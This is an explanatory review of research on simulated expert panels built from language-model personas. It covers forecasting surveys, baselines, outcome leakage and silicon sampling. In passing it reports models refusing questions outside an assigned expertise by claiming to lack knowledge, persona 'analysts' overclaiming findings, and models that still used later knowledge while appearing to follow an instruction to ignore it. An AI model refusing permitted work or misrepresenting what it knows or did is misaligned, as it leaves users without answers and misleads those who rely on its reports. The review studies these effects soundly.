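# Do simulated expert panels of language models add information beyond the prompt?

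## What a simulated panel is and what counts as added information

A simulated expert panel is a set of answers from a language model to one question, each given under a different expert role and then combined into a single forecast or recommendation. The model answers in one call as a labour economist, in the next as a former central banker, and so on, for anywhere from five to several thousand roles. An analyst then combines the answers by taking the average, the median or the majority view. Researchers have built such panels to forecast inflation and to estimate the risk of cyberattacks, mainly to save time and money. A three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months, whereas Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reran a two-round study on ransomware with simulated experts in under eleven minutes, for about 11 dollars.

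Human panelists bring different careers, data and ways of thinking to a question. Simulated panelists usually share one *underlying model* (the language model that produces the answers) and one prompt, and differ only in *persona*, the text that tells the model whom to answer as. So when forty simulated economists agree, it is unclear whether to count their agreement as forty opinions or as one. The question is what the panel adds beyond the prompt and beyond the answers the same model gives without personas.

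### Where the practice comes from

The format descends from the Delphi method, which researchers developed in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an institute set up to advise the US Air Force. In a RAND study of November 1951, seven experts estimated by questionnaire how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. One put the number at 167, another at 367. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features: panelists answer anonymously, they see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and may revise their own, and a statistic such as the median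 of the last round serves as the group's opinion. RAND also published a hostile review, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), in which Sackman judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

Delphi rests on an older idea, the wisdom of crowds. Dalkey argued that a group holds at least as much relevant information as any one member, but also at least as much misinformation, and that a given procedure isn't guaranteed to separate the two. Arithmetic guarantees only that the error of the group's mean never exceeds the average error of its members. In RAND's experiments, where students estimated almanac facts such as the number of telephones in Africa, the typical error kept falling as groups grew to 29 people. Yet the medians were further from the truth than random scatter would explain, because the students shared a bias. Averaging cannot remove an error that everybody makes in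 the same direction, and copies of a single model could easily share such an error.

Simulated respondents come from political science. In *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues wrote first-person backstories from the records of real participants in American surveys and had the model GPT-3 complete them. They named the technique *silicon sampling*. GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose writers are not representative of voters, so Argyle and colleagues drew their backstories from a nationally representative survey and averaged the model's responses across them. This corrects the mix of people, provided that the model simulates each kind of person accurately.

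Most later work follows the recipe that *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) sets out: prompt a model with many personas, treat each call as one draw from that persona's range of answers, and add up the draws. The evidence on how well this works is mixed, according to a review of 25 studies that *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites. An expert panel uses the same method to forecast what will happen, whereas silicon sampling tries to reproduce what people would have said. A simulated economist that answers exactly as a real one would may therefore be no use for forecasting.

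### The parts of a panel prompt

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate 2,368 economists answering 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of experts on the euro area. They printed almost all of one prompt from the first round of 2013. Suppose it is January 2013 and the analyst wants a forecast of next year's inflation.

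| Part of the prompt | Content in the first round of 2013 |
|---|---|
| Question | Forecasts of euro-area inflation, core inflation, growth and unemployment for 2013, 2014, 2015 and 2017 |
| Evidence | The latest figures, including inflation of 2.2% in December 2012; the median human forecasts from the previous round, including 1.8% inflation for 2014; the ECB's statement of 10 January 2013 |
| Framing | Today's date is 16 January 2013, and the model is a participant in the ECB's survey |
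| Answer options | One number for each variable and year, with no ranges or confidence intervals |
| Persona | A political economist with an interest in trade, financial crises and the indebted countries of the euro area |

Only the last row differs between panelists. The shared part already contains much of the forecast. Its evidence includes the human experts' previous answer to the same question, 1.8%, and a statement in which the central bank expects inflation below 2% in 2013 and describes expectations as firmly anchored close to that level.

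The answer options matter less in a forecasting panel than in a policy panel, since a forecaster may write any number. A policy panel on interest rates whose options are "raise", "hold" and "cut" cannot recommend a change in the inflation target. The choice of personas also influences the panel. Iadisernia and Camassa took theirs from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million short biographies, and kept only those with a link to the euro area, in-depth knowledge of monetary policy and a neutral tone. They rejected biographies that described their subject as "optimistic about" or "skeptical of" something, so this filter removed declared optimists and pessimists before the panel made any forecasts.

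In symbols, the answer of panelist *i* is

$$A_i = M(P, \text{persona}_i, \text{seed}_i)$$

where *M* is the model, *P* is the shared prompt, and the seed stands for the random numbers that settle which of several likely words the model writes next. Because of the seed, two calls with the same prompt and the same persona can give different answers.

### The limit on what a panel can know

Let *Y* be the outcome, here inflation in 2014, and *W* the model's weights, the numbers in which training has stored whatever the model learned. Information theory has a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, *mutual information*. I(Y; X) is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero when X is useless for predicting Y. If the analyst picks personas and seeds without knowledge of the outcome, then

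$$I(Y; A_1, \dots, A_n) \le I(Y; W, P)$$

A panel of any size holds no more information about the outcome than the weights and the prompt hold together. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Anyone with the weights and the prompt could draw personas and random seeds, run the panel and read its answers without any more data on the economy of 2014, so any forecast those answers support was already available.

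Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the same simulation argument to systems of agents that exchange messages. An ideal reader of the full context can generate the messages itself, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than that of a reader who sees only the messages. Discussion among panelists does not raise the limit either. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the inequality to debate between copies of one model, where each round uses only the previous round's output, and finds that the solution is to reintroduce the outside evidence.

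The condition about personas is easy to break. An analyst breaks it by keeping the personas that did best on past rounds and then scoring the panel on those same rounds, because the selection used the outcomes. Persona text can also carry facts. The PersonaHub filter counted any mention of the PEPP, a bond-buying programme that the ECB launched in 2020, as depth, and a biography with that detail would add information from 2020 to a prompt dated 2013. The model's weights are a larger source of such information. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so for inflation in 2014 the right-hand side of the formula may include the answer. Iadisernia and Camassa therefore treat the six rounds from 2024 onward separately, as the only ones the model could not have memorised.

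Documents that a panelist retrieves during the run count as part of *P*. If all panelists read the same documents, the only change is a longer *P*. If each reads different ones, the panel as a whole can have more information than any one panelist's prompt contains. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an extreme case in which three agents each see one fair coin flip, and the outcome is whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two flips give no information about the outcome, but all three determine it. Still, an analyst could have put all three flips into one prompt, and a fair baseline would include them.

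Even so, one call may not extract everything the weights and prompt contain. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In the classical sense, they contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader can use it only after decrypting them. A language model is also limited in what it can extract from a text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that Tran and Kiela's result assumes a single agent that uses a long context as fully as a short one, and Tran and Kiela acknowledge that several calls may recover more from a long or noisy text than a single pass does. A panel may therefore do better than a single answer without violating the theorem.

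More calls do not necessarily extract more information, however. In one example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model had to pick one of two outcomes in each call, and it picked the same one 200 times in a row. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave the correct 70/30 split.

### Four comparisons

Claims that a panel works rest on quite different comparisons, and a good result on one says little about the others.

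The weakest baseline is a forecast copied from the prompt. In January 2013, a reader with only the prompt could have copied 1.8% from it as the forecast for 2014. If a panel regularly beats the copied figure, the model's weights are adding information. This isn't evidence that the expert roles help, because a single call without roles uses the same weights.

Comparing a panel with a single answer generated without a persona does not separate the effect of roles from the effect of repetition. Voting or averaging over several answers tends to improve accuracy even when every prompt is identical. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed results from Choi and colleagues (2025) for 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, five agents in debate 71.5%, and a simple vote among five separate answers 74.7%. Across the published studies in the same audit, 123 multi-agent results beat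 a single pass, but 53 of those no longer did better once the baseline could also use several samples. Most of these systems use debate or similar methods, not panels of personas, but comparing them with a single answer creates the same problem.

Comparing a panel with a *no-persona baseline* isolates the effect of the roles. The baseline runs the same prompt the same number of times on the same model, with the persona text removed. Removing one part of a prompt to see what changes is called an *ablation*. Iadisernia and Camassa ran a version of this comparison with 100 plain forecasts per round. If the panelists discuss, matching the number of plain answers to the number of panelists favors the panel, because panelists also read one another's messages. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate among five agents over three rounds used as much text as about 22 separate answers.

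Comparisons with real experts attract the most attention, but they are the weakest test of whether the roles add information. When Lorenz and Fritz reproduced a study of malware risk, their GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. This is a striking result for the model, but GPT-5.1 might come just as close to the experts without assigned roles. In the inflation panel, closeness is even easier to achieve because the prompt includes the experts' last median.

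### Scoring forecasts and defining added information

For a number such as the inflation rate, the usual score is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. Probability forecasts of yes-or-no events can be scored with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, if a panel gives a 70% chance that inflation will exceed 2%, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if inflation does exceed 2% and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

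*Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 70% forecast has a log loss of 0.36 if inflation exceeds 2% and 1.20 if it does not. Log loss grows without limit as a forecaster becomes more certain of the wrong outcome, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. A forecaster who gave 1% to an event that then occurs gets a log loss of 4.6.

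*Added information* is what the panel's answers tell us about the true outcome once the baseline's answers are known:

$$I(Y; A_1, \dots, A_n \mid B)$$

Here *B* stands for the answers of the no-persona baseline, and the vertical bar means "given that we already know". Suppose a reader has seen the baseline's answers to many past questions, along with the outcomes, and makes the best possible use of them. Added information is the average fall in this reader's log loss when they see the panel's answers to a new question as well as the baseline's.

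Suppose a reader who has seen only the baseline gives a 50% chance that inflation will exceed 2%. Their log loss is 0.69 whether or not it does. After seeing the panel's answers, the reader gives 80% half the time and 20% the other half, and these probabilities are accurate in the long run. The expected log loss drops to 0.50, so the panel has added 0.19. If the reader still gives 50% every time, the panel has added nothing, even if its rationales are scholarly.

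Variety alone does not count as added information. Personas that scatter the forecasts at random make the panel look more like a human one, but the scatter adds no information. A better score is not enough either. If the plain model is overconfident and the roles pull every probability halfway back to 50%, the panel's Brier score may well improve, but a reader could have made the same correction to the baseline forecasts, so the panel has added nothing. An analyst who only wants a better score may reasonably accept the improvement, but the claim that simulated experts bring knowledge of their own should meet this stricter standard.

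The data-processing inequality still applies. A panel can add at most the information in the weights and prompt that the baseline has not already extracted. Panelists' answers also overlap, so forty of them may carry no more information than a few independent answers would. That equivalent number of independent answers is called the *effective number of opinions*, or n_eff. To test whether a panel adds information, an analyst needs a long record of resolved questions. The analyst fits a forecast to the baseline's answers on some of the questions, then checks whether including the panel's answers improves the forecast on the rest. Many policy panels have no such record, because a recommendation to raise rates has no true value to score against. For those panels, the useful question is where the panelists' agreement came from.

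### Three sources of agreement

Suppose nearly all the simulated economists forecast 1.8% for 2014. The evidence may support that figure, in which case any competent reader of the data would have said the same. The model's weights may favour that answer whatever the briefing contains. Or the framing and the answer options may have fixed the result, for instance by allowing only a single number and not a range. This last kind of agreement is a *prompt-determined consensus*. It changes when the analyst rewords the question or its options, but remains when the analyst removes or swaps the personas. The median from the previous round is partly evidence and partly framing, because it is a well-informed estimate but also a number the simulated economists can copy.

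Work by Lorenz and Fritz shows the influence of both the evidence in the prompt and the model itself. Their panels estimated how often AI agents succeed on CyberGym, a set of security tasks. When the names of the agents and the benchmark were hidden, the estimates had a correlation of −0.40 with the true rates. Restoring the names and descriptions raised it to 0.92. The evidence clearly drove those estimates, although a name such as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" helps only a model whose weights already contain information about it. The model's own influence appeared in the ransomware study, where first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona.

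The strangest result came from how a question was framed. One worksheet said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the average ransom, but it didn't make clear whether to count victims who refuse to pay. Four of five panelists in the GPT-5.1 panel started from the product of the two figures, about $165,000, as did four of five in a panel that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The human experts had stayed with $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz restated the question to cover only victims who pay, all ten simulated panelists started within 6% of the human figure.

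## Whether expert personas change or improve forecasts

Iadisernia and Camassa's simulated panel for the European Central Bank's survey included a no-persona baseline, so its results show what the personas contributed. They compared 118,400 answers from 2,368 simulated economists with 5,000 answers generated without personas. Each answer contained sixteen forecasts, covering four variables at four horizons from the current year to the long term. One of the variables was core inflation, which excludes energy, food, alcohol and tobacco.

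### The European survey with and without personas

For every variable, horizon and round, Iadisernia and Camassa took the median of the simulated economists' forecasts and measured its distance from the actual figure. They then compared these errors with those of the plain forecasts. The errors differed by 0.01 percentage points on average (p = 0.31), so a difference at least this large would occur about three times in ten if the personas had no effect. A second test, which compared the whole distribution of errors, also found no significant difference (p = 0.28).

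The signs in the paper conflict. The gap in error, defined as personas minus no personas, is positive, which means the personas did slightly worse. But the t-statistic is negative (−1.02), which would mean they did slightly better. Either way, the effect is tiny compared with the panel's average error for next year's inflation, which was 0.95 points in the rounds up to 2023. A gap of 0.01 points with a t-statistic near 1 implies a standard error of about 0.01, so an effect larger than roughly 0.03 points in either direction is unlikely. The real margin is somewhat wider, because the test treats the sixteen forecasts in a round as independent even though they share one prompt and one economy.

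The simulated economists also barely disagreed with one another. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation of their forecasts was 0.030 percentage points in the median round, compared with 0.164 among the human experts. For long-term growth, the figures were 0.018 and 0.300. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, was zero for most variables and horizons, so in a typical round at least half of the 2,368 simulated economists gave the same number. Iadisernia and Camassa don't report the spread of forecasts made without personas, so some or all of the 0.030 may come from random seeds rather than the personas.

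Both versions of the panel had the human experts' medians from the previous round in the prompt, which left the personas little to add. The experiment therefore shows that personas add nothing measurable to a prompt that already includes an expert consensus, but it doesn't show what effect they would have without one. Iadisernia and Camassa leave removing the medians to future work.

The medians also make the comparison with human experts harder to interpret. The experts' consensus tends to move slowly from one quarter to the next, so a model could come close to it by copying the medians. At long horizons, the results look a lot like copying. For long-term core inflation, the simulated and human forecasts had exactly the same error in 94% of comparisons. But a model could also reach the same number by assuming that inflation returns to the central bank's target. Distinguishing between these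 explanations would require a run without the medians.

### The significance tests on win shares

Iadisernia and Camassa describe the differences in accuracy between GPT-4o and the human panel as "statistically significant yet practically modest". Their evidence for significance is a table showing the percentage of comparisons in which each side had the smaller error. For current-year inflation up to 2023, the model won 29% and the humans 28%, with the rest tied, and they mark this difference as significant at the 1% level.

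A lead of one percentage point over 44 rounds cannot be significant, and it cannot even occur, because each round is worth 2.3 points. The problem is clearer in the later period, which has at most six rounds. A fair coin lands heads six times in a row with probability 1/64, or about 0.016, so the one-sided test the paper describes could not reach the 1% level with any result. Yet the table marks every result for that period as significant at 1%.

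The most likely explanation is that the tests count each persona in each round as a separate trial. That would give about 104,000 trials for the earlier period and 14,000 for the later one, enough to make almost any difference look significant. But if nearly all the personas give the same number, one lucky round for the model counts as about 2,000 wins. The real sample size is the number of rounds, and even those overlap, since four consecutive rounds cover forecasts for the same calendar year.

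The paper's formula also counts a tie as a failure to win, and the test compares the share of wins with 50%. A model that tied often and split the remaining comparisons evenly with the humans would therefore appear significantly different from them. These problems do not affect the null result for personas, which rests on the median forecasts and not on the win shares. However, they mean the study gives no sound reason to call either the model or the experts more accurate overall.

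### The American survey

The main evidence on the other side is *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024), which simulated the panel of about forty experts whom the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia polls each quarter. The bank publishes forecasts anonymously but thanks most participants by name on its website. The researchers used those names to find each forecaster's degree, university, employer, job title, location, country of origin and social media presence. GPT-4o mini then answered every survey from 1999 to 2023 in these roles, using the data available at the time and the previous survey's median forecasts.

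The simulated panel often beat the human one. Its average error for current-quarter unemployment was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for the human median. To find out why, Hansen and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another. Their February 2025 draft has the fullest account of this ablation. The table below shows selected errors divided by the error with the full prompt, so 1.10 means an error 10% larger. Each cell gives the result for the current quarter, then for four quarters ahead.

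| Variable | Personas removed | Current data also removed | Past medians also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.90 / 1.02 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 1.09 / 1.13 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.02 / 1.02 | 1.20 / 1.02 | 1.12 / 1.10 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 1.09 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.03 | 1.07 / 1.08 |
| Real GDP | 1.15 / 1.04 | 1.37 / 1.08 | 7.57 / 1.53 |
| Real federal spending | 1.12 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.98 | 66.25 / 14.40 |
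| Average of 22 variables | 1.14 / 1.06 | 1.31 / 1.06 | 8.88 / 2.52 |

Removing the personas raised forecast errors by an average of 14% for the current quarter and 6% for four quarters ahead, but the evidence for personas is weaker than these averages suggest. Only five of the 44 error ratios differ from 1 at the 5% significance level, and about two would do so by chance. For seven of the 22 current-quarter variables, including inflation, the forecasts were better without personas. The largest increase, 85%, is for real consumer spending, where even with personas the average error was fifteen times that of the human experts. Excluding that series lowers the averages to about 11% and 3%.

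Hansen and colleagues write in the draft that accuracy degrades "only slightly" without the forecasters' characteristics. In slides from November 2025, their most recent dated statement, they again say that errors increase slightly. The claim that their study found a clear benefit from personas comes partly from Iadisernia and Camassa, who cite it for "measurable drops" in accuracy when the personas are removed.

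Past human forecasts seem to matter far more. Hansen and colleagues argue that experts know things that no data series records, such as private insights and rules of thumb, and that the model gets some of this knowledge from last quarter's median forecast. But the pattern across variables suggests that most of the effect has a simpler cause. Without any recent figure, the model has to guess the level of a series before it can forecast a change. The enormous increases in error are in quantities such as real GDP and federal spending, which the survey measures in billions of dollars at base-year prices. Inflation and unemployment need no such starting point, and their errors are only 9% to 13% higher than with the full prompt.

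The order of removal also matters, because the researchers removed the medians only after removing the current data. The jump from 1.31 to 8.88 therefore shows the effect of removing the last numbers from the prompt. They did not run a version that kept the data and removed only the medians. For inflation four quarters ahead, where the ratio rises from 1.02 to 1.13, the medians may well carry some expert judgment, but the experiment doesn't show how much that judgment would add if the model still had the data.

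### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the two studies are compared on the same variables. The European study looked at inflation, core inflation, unemployment and growth, all as percentages. In the American study, removing personas changed the error for inflation by −10% in the current quarter and +2% four quarters ahead, for core inflation by −16% and +7%, and for unemployment by +2% at both horizons. These results are close to the European study's null result. The larger increases in error were in series that the European survey doesn't include, such as industrial production (59% in the current quarter) and corporate bond yields (51%).

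The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. Iadisernia and Camassa used GPT-4o but saw similar behavior in preliminary runs with GPT-4o mini, the model Hansen and colleagues used in the American study. Hansen and colleagues also report similar main results with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The personas differ more. The European ones are generic, unnamed descriptions of research interests. The American prompts give the name and employer of a real economist, whose published views may be in the model's training data, so they could draw out information that a generic description does not. Nobody has yet tested this by running both kinds of persona on the same survey.

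Hansen and colleagues suggest that a forecaster's characteristics help the model account for that person's systematic biases. But they prompt the model to be the forecaster, not to correct the forecaster's mistakes. A faithful simulation of a biased economist would reproduce the bias, making the simulated panel more like the human one but no more accurate.

### Leakage of known outcomes

In most rounds of both studies, the model may have learned the outcome during training, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Leakage mostly distorts comparisons with human experts, who did not know what would happen. It has less effect on comparisons between prompts with and without personas, because both use the same model. But it could still hide a real effect of personas, since a persona can't improve a forecast if the model already remembers the answer.

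Hansen and colleagues instructed the model to use only information available at the date of the survey. They also checked for leakage by asking it for the actual values. Its answers were on average about 17 times as far off as its current-quarter forecasts, which they take as evidence that it forecasts rather than recalls. But the ratio again differed between dollar amounts and rates. The recall error was 38 times the forecast error for real GDP, but only 1.03 times for unemployment, 1.09 times for inflation and 0.72 times for the ten-year Treasury yield. The model recalled these rates about as accurately as it forecast them, or better, so the test does not rule out leakage.

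Up to 2023, the simulated panel's median forecast one quarter ahead beat the human median on 16 of 22 variables. In 2024, after the end of the model's training data, it did so on only seven. Four quarters are too few to prove anything, but leakage would cause this kind of decline.

The 2024 figures for the current quarter have a different problem. They show an average error of 0.00 billion dollars for real consumer spending, which totals roughly 16 trillion, while the human median missed by 94 billion. Seven other series also have an error of 0.00. No real forecast is that exact, so the published values may have got into the data supplied to the model, or there may be a mistake in the scoring.

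Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models instructed to disregard later events with models that had no knowledge of them. The instructed models still had an advantage on questions from before their training data ended, even when their written reasoning seemed to follow the instruction. The paper recommends testing forecasting only on events after that date.

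Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) report a contrasting result in *CFOs Meet LLMs*. They had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of specific American companies and predict how optimistic each would say they were about the economy. For the survey of early 2020, they told the model to use nothing from after 14 February. Its optimism scores showed no sign of the coming pandemic, even with web search switched on. They note that this test covers only one quarter. Their choice of target is a better safeguard against memorization, because the officers' individual answers have never been public. Forecasts of inflation or growth lack that safeguard because anyone can look up the outcomes.

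A third approach accepts leakage and tries to cancel it. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, studied forecasts for 2021, when American inflation averaged 6.9% and professional forecasters expected 3.9% on average across the year's surveys. Claude and ChatGPT forecast inflation as an experienced economist, a young one and a neutral one, using data up to each of four dates. At the early dates, the experienced economist predicted higher inflation than the young one, and the gap narrowed as data accumulated. Similarly, in February 2021, Americans over 60, who had lived through the inflation of the 1970s, expected 4.0% inflation, while those under 40 expected 3.0%.

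Stevanović assumes that whatever the models remember about 2021 shifts every persona's forecast equally, and so cancels out when the forecasts are compared. This assumption is the weak point, because a model trained on accounts of the 2021 inflation surge may express that knowledge more readily through a veteran who remembers the 1970s than through a beginner. The gap between the two would then be partly leakage. The experiment does show that a persona can change a forecast when it implies a view of the question. The neutral biographies in the European study implied no such view. Whether the change improves the forecast depends on the year. An economist preoccupied with the 1970s would have been a poor guide to the low inflation of the 2010s, and an analyst who picks that persona for 2021 is already using knowledge of the outcome.

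### Tests on questions with no leakage

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using questions that resolved in December 2024, months after the training data of all the tested models ended. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark covering subjects such as conflict, economics, weather and technology. The control prompt only asked for a probability. Other prompts added one or more instructions, and two told the model to answer as a superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

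A short version of this persona, tried on four models, changed the Brier score by −0.001. A longer version, tried on six models including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, changed it by −0.002. Both changes are improvements, but they are far too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.997 and 0.985 after correction for the number of prompts tested). The standard errors are about 0.005, so an improvement of much more than 0.01 is unlikely. The models had plenty of room to improve, since their average scores of 0.21 to 0.23 were not much better than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%.

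The persona made the models' forecasts more confident, but not more often right. With the short version of the persona, forecasts were on average 17.1 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the control prompt.

Some instructions about method had larger effects, mostly harmful. Telling the models to reason in explicit Bayesian steps raised the Brier score by 0.030. A prompt written by human superforecasters, which asks for odds under several conditions, raised it by 0.023. Asking first how often similar events have happened lowered it by 0.011, but this improvement was significant only in the simpler of the two analyses that Schoenegger and colleagues registered in advance. These were all single answers, so the study tests whether a role improves one forecast, but not whether a mixture of different roles would improve an average.

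### Expert roles on factual questions

Researchers can use factual questions to test whether a role helps a model retrieve what it already knows. In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, asking each question 25 times under every prompt. Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in a field, and others told it that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler.

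On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On the other set, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role. The exception, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved under all five expert roles, by 8.9 percentage points as an engineer. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain on that set, but did significantly better on the science questions when given the role of a young child. Basil and colleagues attribute both results to quirks of the particular models. A few odd results are to be expected with so many combinations of models and roles.

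Personas could lower accuracy more easily than raise it. The ignorant personas often lowered it, and so did some experts from the wrong field. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given an expertise that did not fit the question, it refused to answer in about 10.6 of 25 attempts, typically because it claimed to lack the relevant knowledge. A panel deliberately includes people from different fields, such as an economist, a lawyer and an engineer, so any one question will fall outside some members' expertise. If some of them refuse, the final average omits part of the panel that the analyst designed.

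### What personas do change

All the forecasting ablations used models from 2024 or earlier. Work published in 2026 uses some newer models but mostly measures things other than forecast accuracy. It provides strong evidence that personas affect what models write. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) collected 145,090 posts and comments by simulated users and trained a classifier to guess the persona behind each text. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time among 43 personas, 14 times the chance rate.

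Personas can also change conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents with different personas tested the same hypotheses on the same data, and the share that found support varied considerably with both the persona and the underlying model. The personas differed partly because some tried one statistical specification after another and overclaimed their findings far more often than others did, not because any had superior expertise. Removing the analyses that failed an audit narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. A panel of such analysts would show real disagreement, but some of it would come from bad practice.

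A persona can also change which evidence the model sees. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) separates this from the persona's other effects in an experiment on company filings with nine investor personas, including a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. In one condition, the persona shapes both the search for relevant passages and the answer. In another, all personas get the same passages, so any remaining difference must arise when the model writes its answer. Letting the persona shape the search may add information, because a short seller looking for signs of trouble may find a passage that a neutral search would miss, but a second search without the persona could also find it.

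The study of financial officers is the clearest case of a persona that carries information. Graham and colleagues gave the model each officer's name, job title, company, revenue, workforce and other details. The simulated answers had only 26% of the spread of the human ones for officers who had never answered the survey before, but 90% for those whose own earlier answers were in the prompt. These are different groups of people, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of past answers, but the size of the difference suggests that they add much more variety than a detailed biography does. Past answers are evidence that a model could also use without role-play, if asked to predict what the officer will say next. The study also simulates officers' opinions, so it doesn't show that the added variety makes forecasts of the economy more accurate.

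Many users want a panel more for its reasons than for its number. For example, Lorenz and Fritz told one of their security experts to look for points where a defender could detect an attack, and another to work from the observed behavior of attackers. Roles like these may well bring up risks that a single answer without a persona leaves out, even if the final probabilities hardly change. A fair test would compare the panel with an equal number of answers without personas, or with one prompt that asks for a long list of risks. A classifier that can tell personas apart by their writing cannot show whether they raise different risks, because two experts may describe the same risk in different words.

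## What studies of simulated survey respondents show

Forecasting panels make it hard to check whether a persona works as intended, because a simulated economist may differ from the real one and still forecast more accurately. The check is easier in opinion surveys, where a researcher can build a persona from a real participant's record and compare the simulated answers with the participant's own.

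In silicon sampling, a persona might describe a 47-year-old woman with 14 years of schooling in a small Polish town. The persona leaves out her answers to the questions under study, and the model answers them in her role, usually with a separate call for each question. Researchers can then compare the simulated and real answers in aggregate, using averages, percentages or rankings of groups, or individually, matching each simulated answer to that of the person behind it. A simulated sample can do well on the aggregate comparison and badly on the individual one, since individual errors may cancel out in an average.

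### The founding claim and the first major criticism

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3, given backstories from American election studies, reproduced the relationships between voters' characteristics and their political answers. They called this property *algorithmic fidelity*. Later accounts differ on how much this showed about individuals. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a 90% match with participants' actual votes. But Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, quote the original paper's statement that it does "not evaluate correspondence at the individual level". The backstories also included party identification, which predicts votes much better than it predicts most attitudes.

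A year later, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) made the first major criticism. Verasight reports that the paper found synthetic answers varied far less than those of real participants in the American National Election Studies, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. According to Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, the links between traits and answers also differed from those in the human data.

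### Simulated respondents matched to real people

In *Answering the persona, not the person* (completed in November 2026), Suchecki and Florès look for a process that would explain both the early success and the criticism. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, so a commercial motive for the unfavorable results is unlikely.

The study drew 500 participants from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey, 14,000 people in all, and created one persona for each person. A persona listed 31 traits from the person's survey record: country, nine facts such as age, schooling and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about nature or following rules. Two inexpensive models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 questions as each persona, on subjects including trust, politics, immigration, climate and religion.

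To measure how tightly a persona fixes an answer, Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict answers from the 31 traits, once for the real people and once for each model. The share of variance that the regression predicts is called R². Because simulated answers may be more or less spread out than human ones, they also converted the result into human units:

$$\text{explained variance} = R^2 \times \frac{\text{variance of simulated answers}}{\text{variance of human answers}}$$

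The table shows averages over the 15 questions. The last row estimates how many independent patterns the answers contain, out of a possible 15.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Explained variance, human units | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Unexplained variance, human units | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
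| Independent patterns in the answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The traits account for about a fifth of the differences between real people's answers. The rest comes from everything a 31-line profile leaves out, including personal history, mood and mistakes in filling out the survey. In the simulated answers, the same traits produce 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation and leave little unexplained. This is *over-determination*, where the persona determines the simulated answer much more tightly than the same traits determine a real person's.

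For noise alone to explain why people's survey answers look less predictable than GPT-5-mini's, it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

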